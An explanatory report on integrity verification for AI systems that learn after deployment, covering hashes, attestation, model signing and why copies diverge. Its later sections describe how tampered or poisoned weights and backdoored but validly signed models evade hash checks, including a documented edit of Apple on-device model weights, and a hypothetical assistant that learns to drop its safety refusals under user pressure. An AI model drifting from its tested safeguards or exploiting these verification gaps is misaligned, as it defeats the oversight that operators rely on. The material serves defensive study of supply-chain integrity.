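# Verifying AI systems that keep learning after deployment

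## How fixed software is checked, and what changes when a system learns

Integrity verification checks that the software in use is the same software its maker tested and approved. For ordinary programs, this means comparing short fingerprints of files. The comparison works because an ordinary program does not rewrite itself, so a copy that has run in a hospital for three years should contain the same bytes as on the day it was installed, and so should every other copy. Some AI systems are designed to keep learning after release, from new data and interactions with people. Copies in different places therefore come to differ from the approved copy and from each other, even when nothing has gone wrong.

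### Hashes, signatures and reference values

A cryptographic hash function computes a fixed-length string, the hash, from a file of any size. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits whether the input is a line of text or a hundred-gigabyte AI model, and the same file gives the same hash on every machine. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies it in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015). NIST calls these functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to construct a file that fits a given hash, or to find two different files with the same hash. The difficulty of finding two such files is called collision resistance.

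Collisions must exist, since there are more possible files than 256-bit strings, but finding one is impractical. An attacker who tries files at random can expect a match only after roughly 2^128 attempts, far more than anyone can make. Hash functions can become less secure as attacks improve, though. An ordinary PC can produce a collision for MD5, an older function, in seconds, while published collision attacks on SHA-256 work only on versions cut down to 31 of its 64 rounds.

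Changing a single bit of the file flips about half of the hash's 256 bits in an unpredictable pattern, so the hashes of the two versions differ as much as those of two unrelated files. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two files differ, which is enough for software that should never change, but it doesn't show how large the difference is or what it does.

A hash alone does not identify who produced a file, so an attacker who replaces the file on a download page can replace the published hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, the signer combines its hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the file and that only the owner of the private key could have made it. This guarantee depends on the strength of the signature method. Matishak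 and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported in December that the US National Security Agency had told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several unapproved methods, some of them widely used for signing software. The agency's guidance does not describe those methods as broken.

The remaining ingredient is the reference value, the approved hash with which a checker compares a freshly measured one.

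### One check, step by step

Suppose a hospital's records system sends patient data only to machines in a known good state. When a device on the network requests data, the check works as follows.

1. The vendor of the device's software builds a release, tests it, hashes its components and signs the result. The hashes become the reference values.
2. Before installing the release, the device checks the vendor's signature, which rules out tampering on the way.
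3. When the device starts, a small program in read-only memory hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) before running it. The bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel before running that, and the kernel can do the same for an application. These hashes are the start-up measurements.
4. The records system's side sends a fresh random number. Hardware in the device signs the measurements together with that number, using a key that software on the device cannot read. The random number prevents the device from replaying an old, clean answer.
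5. A checking service confirms that the signature comes from genuine hardware and compares each measurement with its reference value.
6. If they match, the records system sends the data.

The signed bundle in step 4 is an attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334) provides the common vocabulary for the procedure. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most internet protocols. The device is called the Attester, its signed measurements are Evidence, the checking service is the Verifier, and the records system, which acts on the outcome, is the Relying Party. Two other roles give the Verifier information it needs in advance. A Reference Value Provider, typically a manufacturer, supplies the known-good values, and an Endorser, typically the hardware maker, vouches that the device can measure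 and sign reliably.

Because the roles are separate, the hospital doesn't need to keep a list of every approved kernel. Instead, it stores the public key of a Verifier it trusts. The Verifier's result can reach the Relying Party in two ways. In the "passport" arrangement, the device collects the result from the Verifier and can present it to any Relying Party. In the "background-check" arrangement, the Relying Party receives the raw Evidence and passes it to the Verifier.

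Two details of the architecture matter for systems that learn. First, the chain of measurements has to start somewhere. Nothing measures the program in read-only memory, so the Verifier has to trust it on the basis of the Endorser's statement. Security engineers call such a component a root of trust. Second, Birkholz and colleagues define reference values more loosely than most practitioners do. The usual terms, such as "golden measurements", assume a test of equality. The paper's definition allows any sort of comparison, so the architecture doesn't require hashes to match exactly, although practitioners have found exact matching workable for fixed files.

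Trusted hardware comes in two main forms. A Trusted Platform Module is a security chip that stores and signs measurements, but it relies on other components to supply them. A trusted execution environment is a protected region of a processor, isolated even from the machine owner's privileged software, that can sign a report on what was loaded into it. How much an attestation proves depends on how much of the machine it covers. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, warn that attestation today mainly covers a few system components, so a clever adversary could mislead the party relying on it.

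### Signing AI models

An AI model is stored as a set of files, which vendors have begun to sign as they sign programs. When Google announced the first stable version of a signing library built with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, it explained that signing helps protect models as they pass between teams. One team trains a large general model, another adapts it to a task, and a third builds it into an application, often at different companies and with public model repositories in between. At each handover, someone could alter the weights or plant a backdoor, and inspection would not reveal it because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code.

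The library first computes a hash for every file in the model and writes the file paths and hashes into a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. The developer then signs the manifest. Sigstore, a free set of signing tools, ties the signature to an existing login identity, so developers don't have to guard a long-lived key, and records it in a public log that anyone can audit. To verify the model, a user supplies it with the signature and the expected signer's identity, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the format, which is now an industry specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF has since integrated it into two large repositories, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. NVIDIA has signed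 all of its own models in NGC since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

Large models can be slow to hash. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, found that hashing GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion weights and is small by current standards, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. They authenticated models up to 269 times faster by moving the work to the graphics chips that run the model. Their system can also hash each layer of a network separately, so if a developer retrains only some layers, an auditor can confirm that the others haven't changed.

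### What a passed check supports

A passed check supports the inference that the vendor shipped the same software it tested, and that this software is what is now running. If both are true, the test results apply to the running copy. However expensive the tests are, the vendor runs them on only one copy, and a comparison that takes seconds extends the results to a million others.

Other evidence besides test scores depends on this inference. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what a released language model accumulates over its lifetime, including a benchmark report, a red-team review (a deliberate attempt to make the model misbehave), integration tests and, increasingly, an external sign-off. All of these refer to one exact set of stored numbers.

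The inference carries over only what the tests established, so a signed model can still be a bad one. Google says its guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised, since a developer whose training data an attacker has poisoned will sign the resulting model in good faith. Cryptography also doesn't ensure that a vendor signs the same build it tested; that depends on the vendor's procedures.

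The link from shipped to running has a weakness of its own, which is time. A start-up measurement describes what the machine loaded and is silent about later changes in memory. A device can pass at eight in the morning and be under an intruder's control by nine. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a public draft from the research organisation MITRE and two companies, propose to repeat the check for as long as the machine runs. Their design gathers evidence at three layers:

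- the platform, meaning genuine hardware with approved firmware;
- the image, meaning the files that the machine loaded;
- the runtime, meaning the kernel's structures in memory, the processes that start and the network connections they open, each compared with a list or profile of what the operator expects.

Trust is withdrawn at once if any active layer fails or if no report arrives within the time limit, which is recommended to be twice the normal reporting interval. One gap acknowledged in the draft is that an attacker who stays within the expected profile will not trigger the runtime layer.

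An AI model's weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, too much to hash at every start, so Spina and colleagues store them under authenticated encryption, which makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the stored data. This protects the weights until they are loaded. For later changes in the model's behavior, the draft framework provides a connection point for outside monitoring tools and leaves the format of the evidence to a future revision. As it stands, continuous attestation is mostly a way to detect intruders in a machine whose contents should not change.

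In *Composable Attestation*, Sun and Evans (2026) expect, by contrast, that the parts of an AI system, including model parameters, will change often in normal operation. They combine a separate proof for each component, so a change to one component requires a new proof only for that component. Re-measuring therefore takes little work, but the method does not supply an approved value to compare the new measurement with, which is the harder problem for a system that learns.

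### What learning changes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large language model has somewhere between a billion and a trillion of them. Training sets their values. A training program runs the network on a batch of examples, scores the errors with a formula called the loss, and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, gives a formula for one such step, which in simpler notation reads

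$$W_{t+1} = W_t - r_t \, g_t + n_t$$

$W_t$ is the set of all the weights at step $t$. The program computes the gradient $g_t$ from that step's batch of data. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the formula subtracts it. The learning rate $r_t$ sets the size of the step, and $n_t$ is random noise from the training process. In most products, the vendor stops training before release, and the deployed model only computes outputs. A self-adapting model continues training after release, using its users' data as the batches.

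Retraining every weight takes a lot of computing power, so developers often leave the base model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. A typical adapter consists of two thin grids of weights, whose product is added to a large grid in the base model. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of width 8 for that grid has 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Training the adapter changes the system's outputs, but the hash of the base model's file stays the same because the file has not changed.

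A system can also learn without changing its weights. Persistent memory is notes or records that the system stores in one session and reads back in later ones, such as a user's preferences or the steps that solved an earlier problem. These notes become part of the model's input and change its behaviour. Some systems store learned skills in a similar way, as procedures or short programs for reuse. All of this is part of the system's "state", which means everything in an installation that learning can change and that affects its behaviour. A check that covers only the main weights file would pass an installation whose adapter and memory had changed completely.

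### Four kinds of deployment

How much trouble learning causes depends on where it happens and who shares the result.

A frozen model does not learn after release. Every copy therefore stays identical to the released file, and the ordinary check applies in full.

Many vendors replace their models in discrete versions. Each version is frozen while it is in service and has its own hash, so the check still works if the vendor announces the change and publishes new reference values, but vendors often do not. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites several studies in which commercial models changed substantially without notice to users, and points out that the model named in compliance documents may then differ from the one answering requests. Vendors would fix this problem by disclosing each change.

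A shared model that learns centrally takes in experience from many users but keeps one common state. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which client data flows back to the developer's pipeline to improve the training set and then the model. In federated learning, a variant, participants train copies on their own data and send back only the changes, which a server merges into the common model. The copies differ only until the merge. A slow cycle looks like a series of versions, but a fast one soon leaves the approved version out of date. Nagaraj calls the period since the last formal validation the "Continuous Validation Gap". Even with a fast cycle, an inspector who examines the one current state has examined what every user gets.

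An installation that learns locally keeps what it learns. It may be a warehouse robot that adjusts its own weights, or an assistant that maintains a separate memory for each customer. A vendor's data centre that holds a million customers' memories beside one frozen model counts as a million installations, because the location of the hardware doesn't matter. Per-installation divergence arises in full only with local learning. In the equation above, central learning produces a single sequence of weights, $W_0, W_1, W_2, \ldots$. With local learning, each installation has its own batches and therefore its own sequence, and the vendor has tested and signed only one state across all those sequences, $W_0$.

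## How identical copies come to differ

Per-installation divergence is the growing difference between copies that started in the same state and then learned separately. Suppose two household robots leave the factory with identical files. After a year of learning, one in a flat with two cats and the other in a house with stairs, their files no longer match. Copies can diverge because they have different experiences, but also because they learn from the same examples in a different order, random choices in training differ, or calculations are rounded differently.

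### A model with one weight

Without its noise term, the learning step from the previous section is

$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} - \text{learning rate} \times \text{gradient}$$

A model with a single weight $w$, which predicts $wx$ for an input $x$, shows how this rule separates copies. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, where $y$ is the target, or correct answer. The gradient is $(wx - y)\,x$, the error times the input. Every copy starts with $w = 1.0$ and uses a learning rate of 0.1.

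One copy receives the input 1 with the target 2. It predicts 1, which is too low by 1, so the gradient is −1 and the weight moves to 1.1. Another copy receives the same input with the target 0. Its prediction is too high by 1, and its weight moves to 0.9. The copies differ after one example, even though both followed the approved rule exactly.

Now give two copies the same two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 1), in opposite orders:

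| Order | Weight after first example | Error on second example | Gradient | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), then (2, 1) | 1.1 | 2.2 − 1 = 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.86 |
| (2, 1), then (1, 2) | 0.8 | 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 | −1.2 | 0.92 |

Order matters because the gradient depends on the current weight, so the first example changes the effect of the second. More training on the same examples can widen the gap. If each copy keeps cycling through the two examples in its own order, the first copy settles at about 0.70 at the end of each cycle and the second at about 0.83, and the gap grows from 0.06 to 0.13. A developer could remove the gap by computing one gradient from both examples together, or by gradually lowering the learning rate, which would bring both copies towards 0.8. Neither fix suits an installation that learns from events as they happen, because it can't wait for the full set of examples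 and has to keep the learning rate high enough to go on learning.

### Random choices and rounding

Training programs use random numbers on purpose. They shuffle the examples and add variety by altering them, for instance by flipping an image. Many also switch off random parts of the network at each step so that it doesn't depend on any one part. When a developer adds an adapter, the program usually fills some of it with random starting values. All these choices come from a random-number generator, which computes its whole sequence from a starting number called the seed. A developer who fixes the seed gets the same choices every time.

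Rounding is harder to control. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics chips (GPUs), which do most AI computation, split a large sum among many parallel threads. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the order in which they combine the partial results can vary with scheduling and with how many inputs they process at once. The resulting difference usually affects only the last few digits, but during training it enters the gradient, which changes the weights and therefore every later gradient.

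Hardware can make identical copies differ even when a developer has fixed everything else. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes repeated training runs with the same starting weights, data order and image alterations. The finished models agreed on every prediction when they were trained on ordinary processors, but not when they were trained on GPUs or on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

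Developers can often force a GPU library to add numbers in a fixed order, but this makes it slower. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) report a slowdown of around 15 percent for the library they tested, which typically runs without this setting to save time.

### How far apart the copies end up

Summers and Dinneen also measured the effect of each cause separately. For each one, they trained a small image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, while holding the other causes fixed. The models were all about 90 percent accurate, but two of them typically disagreed on 10.7 percent of the test images when the starting weights varied, 10.6 percent when the order of the data varied, and 10.5 percent when only rounding varied. Changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer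 can represent had about the same effect. In one such pair, the two models were ten percentage points apart in accuracy after three passes through the data, although both finished at about 90 percent.

The similar figures suggest that training amplifies any initial difference to about the same size, whatever its cause. Equal accuracy scores don't reveal the resulting difference, because two equally accurate models can be wrong about different pictures.

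*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) examines the same process in language models with a billion weights. Three runs started from identical weights, with the same seed, code and settings, two on one machine and the third on another with the same type of GPU. After one training step, between 93 and 96 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed, by about 2.5 millionths of the overall size of the weights. By step 100 the difference had grown to about 2 percent. The two runs on the same machine had separated almost as far as the pair on different machines, so a vendor could not prevent this by giving every customer the same hardware.

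Chang and colleagues also repeated one complete training run of 69,369 steps on their own hardware and software, using the same seed and data order. They compared the final weights with the original's by cosine similarity, a measure of direction that is 1 for identical sets of weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.110 for the repeat and 0.0004 for a run with a different seed, so fixing the seed and data order preserved only a faint resemblance.

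All these models started from random weights, whereas a deployed installation starts from a finished model, which makes it steadier. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the effect by switching off all randomness, including rounding differences. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, disturbed one copy slightly and then trained both in exactly the same way. They then blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions. If the blends perform worse than either original, the two networks have settled on different solutions. Disturbing a single weight reliably produced this result early in training, but not later. Networks that had already been through pretraining, the first phase of training on general data, withstood disturbances orders of magnitude larger than networks with random weights could. However, this varied greatly by task,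 and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

The figures for training from scratch therefore probably overstate what rounding alone does to an installation in use. Studies of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further, come closer to that situation. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three adapters trained with the same seed varied about as much in accuracy as six trained with different seeds. The standard deviations were 0.24 and 0.25 percentage points, with average accuracy about 75 percent. The adapters were therefore not reproducible, but their overall scores were close. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports an exact repeat, in which a classifier with about 400 million weights, retrained with the same seed and without forced ordering, gave the same output probabilities on every test item, but it notes that such matches are not guaranteed.

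The order of the data can have a much larger effect when there is little data, as in an installation's first weeks. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models to translate from English into Afrikaans, German and Filipino. For each combination of model and language, they drew ten sets of 100 sentence pairs and trained on each set in ten different orders, then did the same with sets of 500. Order accounted for between 53 and 94 percent of the variance in translation quality, more than the choice of sentences did. Two features of the design probably raise that share. Each order had its own seed, so the share includes any other effects of the seed and the hardware. The sets also all came from the same collection, so they differed less than a law firm's experience would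 differ from a hospital's.

In one of their examples, the word *panalangin* ("prayer") appeared at step 91 of a model's training on Filipino data, and the model then wrongly inserted it into 253 of 1,012 test sentences. In a second copy, trained on the same data in a different order, the word appeared at step 14 and the model never made this mistake. A user of the first copy would notice the fault, but a technician who inspected its training data would find the same sentences that were used to train the second.

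The order of learning also leaves a trace inside the model. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on six sets of data, one after another. Using the models' internal activity, a simple classifier could distinguish material in the first set from material in the last with about 85 percent accuracy, even when training changed only an adapter. When the researchers mixed the six sets from the start, the classifier did no better than guessing.

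### What changes in current products

Most people who use AI in late 2026 use a model whose weights do not change between releases. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in January, describes the weights of leading models as frozen after deployment, so telling a chatbot that it did well does not change them. In mid-2026, Jack Morris, a co-founder of the start-up Engram, still called the inability to acquire personal knowledge after training the core problem of current AI (AI Engineer, *Scaling Compute on Context*, 2026).

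Vendors have a commercial reason to keep weights fixed, which Gabe Goodhart of IBM summed up as "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Goodhart added that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users. Users could also teach a model bad behavior, which raises the question of which changes are legitimate.

The largest assistants learn through memory instead. In *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, Hornstein reported in November that OpenAI's ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, keeps notes on their preferences and feedback in an "auto memory". Transformer describes Claude's memory as a separate database that the model consults when needed. Two people using the same version of an assistant may therefore get different answers to the same question, even though the weights are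 identical. This is probably the most widespread form of divergence.

Adapters are also used commercially. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers train adapters for its Gemini models, and each adapter takes up about as much storage as a short phone video. The resulting systems differ from customer to customer, but they change only when a customer runs a new training job, so they resemble a series of private versions more than a system that learns continuously.

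Engram goes further by training pretrained models on each customer's own information, according to AI Engineer's *Engram*, a profile based on the company's announcements. In its research with Harvey, a legal AI company, Engram combines knowledge stored in the model's parameters with structured notes and document search. Engram also builds on Cartridges, a method that two of its founders helped develop. Cartridges processes a collection of documents in advance to train a compact cache, a block of numbers that the model can use almost as if it had just read the documents. The base weights can stay unchanged. To capture the whole state of such an installation, an inspector would need the parameters, the notes, the documents and any caches.

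It is less clear how continuous Engram's training is. In its June launch announcement, carried by Venture Capital Access Online, Engram promised each customer a unique and "continuously improving memory". As of August, its first product was an interface for building agents that work in large shared workspaces. Its agents for the note-taking service Notion were still in development, and its work with Microsoft 365 was a pilot. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes an always-training personal model as something the founders imagine for the future. Morris also reported that the gains in early experiments levelled off, regardless of how much data the team generated or how long it trained.

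Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reported that MVTec, which makes industrial machine-vision software, announced a continual-learning feature in June that lets its deep-learning models adapt to changing production conditions. A plant that retrains an inspection model on pictures of its own parts, under its own lighting, ends up with weights that no other plant has. Those weights are harder to verify than a chatbot's memory, which a person can read.

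Robots may add learned skills, such as a saved sequence of movements for opening a stiff drawer. *Governable Individuals* (2026), a proposal for identifying robots and other physical agents that keep learning, predicts that weights, skills and memory will all drift over the machine's life. Some research systems also store memory in weights. Google's Titans design pairs a frozen main model with a small memory network that updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens.

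Configuration is the last part of the state that can differ. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation) and the list of tools that an agent may use. *KYA* (2026), a proposed trust layer for AI agents, computes a hash over 18 such fields. In its example, the hash stays constant for 17 days and changes on day 18, when someone edits the system prompt without review. A human edit like this can change behaviour as much as learning can, but configuration is part of what an installation learns only if the system may rewrite its own instructions or add its own tools.

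### Changes that are not divergence

If an AI system behaves differently than it did last month, or differently from a colleague's copy, the user cannot tell why from the behaviour alone. Learning is one of four common explanations.

| What happened | Has the stored state changed? | Are the copies still identical? |
|---|---|---|
| The installation learned | Yes | No |
| The outside world changed | No | Yes |
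| The answer varied at random | No | Yes |
| The vendor installed an update | Yes | Yes, if every copy received it and none has learned |

A fixed model can get worse when the world changes. A fraud detector that never learns will miss new kinds of fraud, and every copy will miss them equally. Nagaraj notes that established guidance on managing model risk calls this "model drift" and assumes that the model itself stays the same. A model that keeps learning changes along with its surroundings. New kinds of fraud reach some banks before others, and each bank's copy adjusts to the cases it processes, so the copies diverge.

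Random variation between answers is easy to mistake for learning. Most chatbots pick each word partly by chance, and rounding can change a reply even when they don't. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can determine which is chosen, and the rest of the reply depends on that word. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes a test in which the same small language model received identical requests on two types of GPU. The exact text differed in about 58 percent of the replies, but accuracy stayed within one percentage point in every configuration tested.

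Engineers can remove some of this variation with little slowdown. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) traces part of it to one operation in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The operation gave different outputs when researchers replayed identical inputs through identical adapter weights. A version that adds numbers in a fixed order eliminated the variation observed on a given setup and took 1.69 percent longer. Where some randomness remains, an investigator can switch off learning in one installation and ask it the same question many times. The spread of the answers shows how much variation to expect from an unchanged state, and a difference between two installations is evidence of divergence only if it exceeds that spread.

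A vendor update moves every copy to the same new version, but it may not remove existing differences between copies. A customer's stored notes can outlast several versions of the model that reads them, and each new version may interpret old notes differently. After an update, each installation may therefore run a combination of new weights and old memory that the vendor has never tested.

### Counting the states

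If a company has 10,000 installations that each learn once a day, they pass through 10,000 × 365 = 3.65 million states in a year. This assumes that no two updates lead to the same state, which is realistic for weights trained on different data. A vendor that releases a new frozen model every month has 12 states to approve in a year, however many customers it serves.

Recording the states takes little storage if a hash of each is enough. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the whole year's hashes would fit into about 117 megabytes. Storing the states themselves would take 365 petabytes if each were a 100-gigabyte set of weights, though far less if the installations changed only adapters or notes.

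Smaller updates do not reduce the amount of testing needed, because a new adapter or a new page of notes can affect any answer the system gives. If testing one state took an hour, testing all of them would take one machine about 417 years. A company could spread the work over several hundred machines and finish within the year, but tests of an advanced model can take much longer than an hour, and some need human experts. More frequent updates would also create more states to test. Installations that updated after every conversation, at 50 conversations a day, would produce 182.5 million states a year.

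## Why a hash of the initial state cannot show that later changes were legitimate

If a frozen model's weights no longer match the approved hash, its owner has good reason to suspect tampering or damage. A household robot that has been learning for a year will fail the same comparison even if nobody has touched it. The argument that the comparison has stopped being useful goes as follows:

1. Comparing hashes tests only whether a state is identical to a known state.
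2. An installation that learns as intended leaves its initial state.
3. The states it can legitimately reach depend on data it receives after release, so nobody can list their hashes in advance.
4. When two hashes differ, the difference doesn't show how much the state changed or what changed it.
5. A mismatch with the initial state therefore doesn't separate learning from tampering.

### How much a mismatch reveals

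A failed check is strong evidence of tampering only if untampered copies rarely fail it. Assume that someone has tampered with 1 percent of installations and that tampering always changes the hash. Assume also that honest copies of a fixed program fail once in 10,000 checks, for instance because of a damaged disk or an outdated reference value. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of tampering after a mismatch:

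$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.99$$

Among a million installations, all 10,000 tampered ones fail, along with 99 of the 990,000 honest ones. Nearly every alarm is real.

For a learner whose honest copies always differ from the initial state, the 0.0001 becomes 1:

$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 1} = 0.01$$

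All million installations now raise an alarm, so the investigator learns nothing from the check. The 1 percent starting figure is only an assumption, but a mismatch would also leave a starting figure of 20 percent unchanged.

Between these extremes, the value of the check falls quickly:

| Honest copies that mismatch | Probability of tampering after a mismatch |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 50.3% |
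| 1 in 10 | 9.2% |
| 1 in 2 | 2.0% |
| All | 1.0% |

Ordinary software can also change after its initial hash is recorded. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues with Keylime, an open-source system that keeps checking the files on remote machines. In these experiments, unexpected operating-system updates caused uncompromised machines to fail the checks. Operators can reduce these false alarms by regenerating the list of acceptable files, which is possible because somebody knows what the update contained.

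A matching hash can also be suspicious in a system that keeps learning. If every working copy should have changed by now, a copy that still has its initial hash either is not learning or has returned to its starting state, perhaps because somebody reset it.

### One state, several histories

In the one-weight model, a copy that started at 1.0 and learned from the examples (1, 2) and (2, 1), in that order, ended at 0.86. An intruder who can write to the file could enter 0.86 directly. The two files would contain the same bytes and therefore have the same hash.

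An attacker who can't write to the file but can influence the training data can still change the weight. If the attacker supplies the input 1 with the target −0.4, the model predicts 1, which is 1.4 too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.14, to 0.86. This copy then matches the other two, except that rounding might change the last digit.

Any check that examines only the present state must therefore return the same result for all three copies, even if it compares every weight instead of a hash. Such a check might still reveal that a state is dangerous, whoever produced it, but an inspector needs to know something about the history of the change to tell whether it was permitted.

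The vendor doesn't know what state honest learning would have produced, so an intruder can substitute any state that looks plausible. The intruder doesn't need to match the honest state exactly, which would be very unlikely in a model with billions of weights.

*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examines the small AI models that Apple builds into its operating systems. Three of them, which predict the user's interactions, the use of on-screen widgets and streaming bandwidth, have a setting that lets a device retrain them for its user. Agyemang and colleagues conclude that such personalisation is "at the file level indistinguishable from tampering".

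They also tampered with the interaction model, on a virtual iPhone from which they had removed Apple's restrictions. Overwriting four weights, 16 bytes of a 208-byte file, flipped the model's prediction on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. They found nothing that checked the weights when the model ran, and point out that a hash of each file would have caught the edit with little overhead. That is true of the copy Apple ships, which retraining never overwrites. But if they had edited a file that the phone had already retrained, it would not have matched Apple's hash before or after the edit, so the comparison could not have revealed the tampering.

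### Why nobody can list the legitimate states

Ordinary software also changes legitimately. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) points out that a verifier that only compares hashes with an approved list can't tell a malicious change from an update. The solution is for the update to include digital signatures for the files it changes, so that the verifier can accept the new hashes.

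This works because the new files exist before anyone installs them. Local learning creates the new state on the customer's machine, using data that the vendor may never see. The vendor could sign that state afterwards, but would first need some reason to believe the change was good.

The vendor also could not work out every possible result beforehand. An assistant that learns from 300 ratings, each a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, has 2^300 possible sequences of feedback. That is about 2 × 10^90, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some sequences may lead to the same state, but a list covering even a tiny fraction of them would be too large to store.

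If the vendor did obtain the data, it could try to repeat the learning and compare the results. Developers can check ordinary programs this way when builds are reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code in the same environment gets the same bytes. A different hash then exposes a compromised build machine. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, explain why outsiders can't recompute a trained model in this way. They describe an attacker who takes over a developer's training machines and produces a backdoored model whose records have valid signatures because the legitimate machines signed them. An auditor who repeats the training on clean machines will get a different hash. Cesarano and Monperrus write that this mismatch "proves nothing", because the hashes would also have differed if nobody had tampered with the original training.

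Some training runs repeat exactly, but any method that verifies learning by replaying it must first control the hardware, the software and the order of the data.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) examines the national security risk of attackers secretly swapping a model's weights for a poisoned version. It recommends that developers periodically compare the models they serve with reference hashes. This is much harder during training because the weights change so often that "there is no stable reference hash to check against".

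Banerjee and Aarne were writing about training at the developer, which eventually ends. The developer can then test the finished model and hash it. An installation that learns throughout its working life never has a finished model, so a difficulty that lasts for months in a laboratory lasts for as long as the installation is in use.

### Keeping the released file recoverable

*In-Cell Learning* proposes a way for a model to learn without leaving its known state. Many released models store each weight in four bits, which means the developer has rounded it to one of 16 values on a scale shared by a block of weights. A range of numbers rounds to each value, and the method moves the weights only within those ranges, so their rounded values don't change.

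Suppose the permitted values in the one-weight model include 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. A weight released as 1.0 could move anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 and still round to 1.0. The method would allow a move to 1.08 but not to 0.86, which rounds to 0.8.

Several models trained with this method learned between 83 and 99 percent of a set of real facts. In the largest test, rounding about 24 billion updated weights recovered the released value every time. An operator can therefore check the recovered file against its original hash, or remove the update and return to exactly the approved model.

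But the model that answers users runs on the updated weights. The researchers don't claim that the original test results apply to it, and their measurements suggest that those results wouldn't hold. In one series of updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 8.2 percentage points after the first set of facts, while the released file remained fully recoverable. The matching hash shows that the operator can restore that file, without showing that the current behaviour is acceptable.

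### Hashing more often, or hashing the learning program

Replacing an outdated reference hash with a new one after every update would not show whether the updates were legitimate. If the installation sent each new hash to the vendor, the vendor would have an exact record of which state was running at which time. But an intruder's change would also produce a new hash, which would look no different from the others. Nagaraj therefore proposes that each log entry contain a hash, a time and a measure of how much the model's outputs have changed, and argues that all three are necessary.

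Alternatively, the vendor could hash the program that does the learning. This program doesn't change, so the usual check works on it. If the machine also prevents everything else from writing to the weights, an intruder can no longer set a weight to 0.86 directly. But the hash doesn't cover the training data, so the approved program would still process the example with the target −0.4 as it would any other.

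The data can make a system less safe even without an attacker. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that updates its weights according to what satisfies its users. When CodeBot refuses a request that looks like hacking, some users reply that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot learns to refuse less often. The learning program's hash would match throughout, even though the results of CodeBot's pre-release safety test no longer describe its behavior.

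### Accepting small changes

A vendor might decide to tolerate small differences. Hashes can't support such a rule, because even a tiny change to a file produces an unrelated hash. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Integrity* that a 32-byte hash also can't distinguish a typical adapter update from an arbitrary modification.

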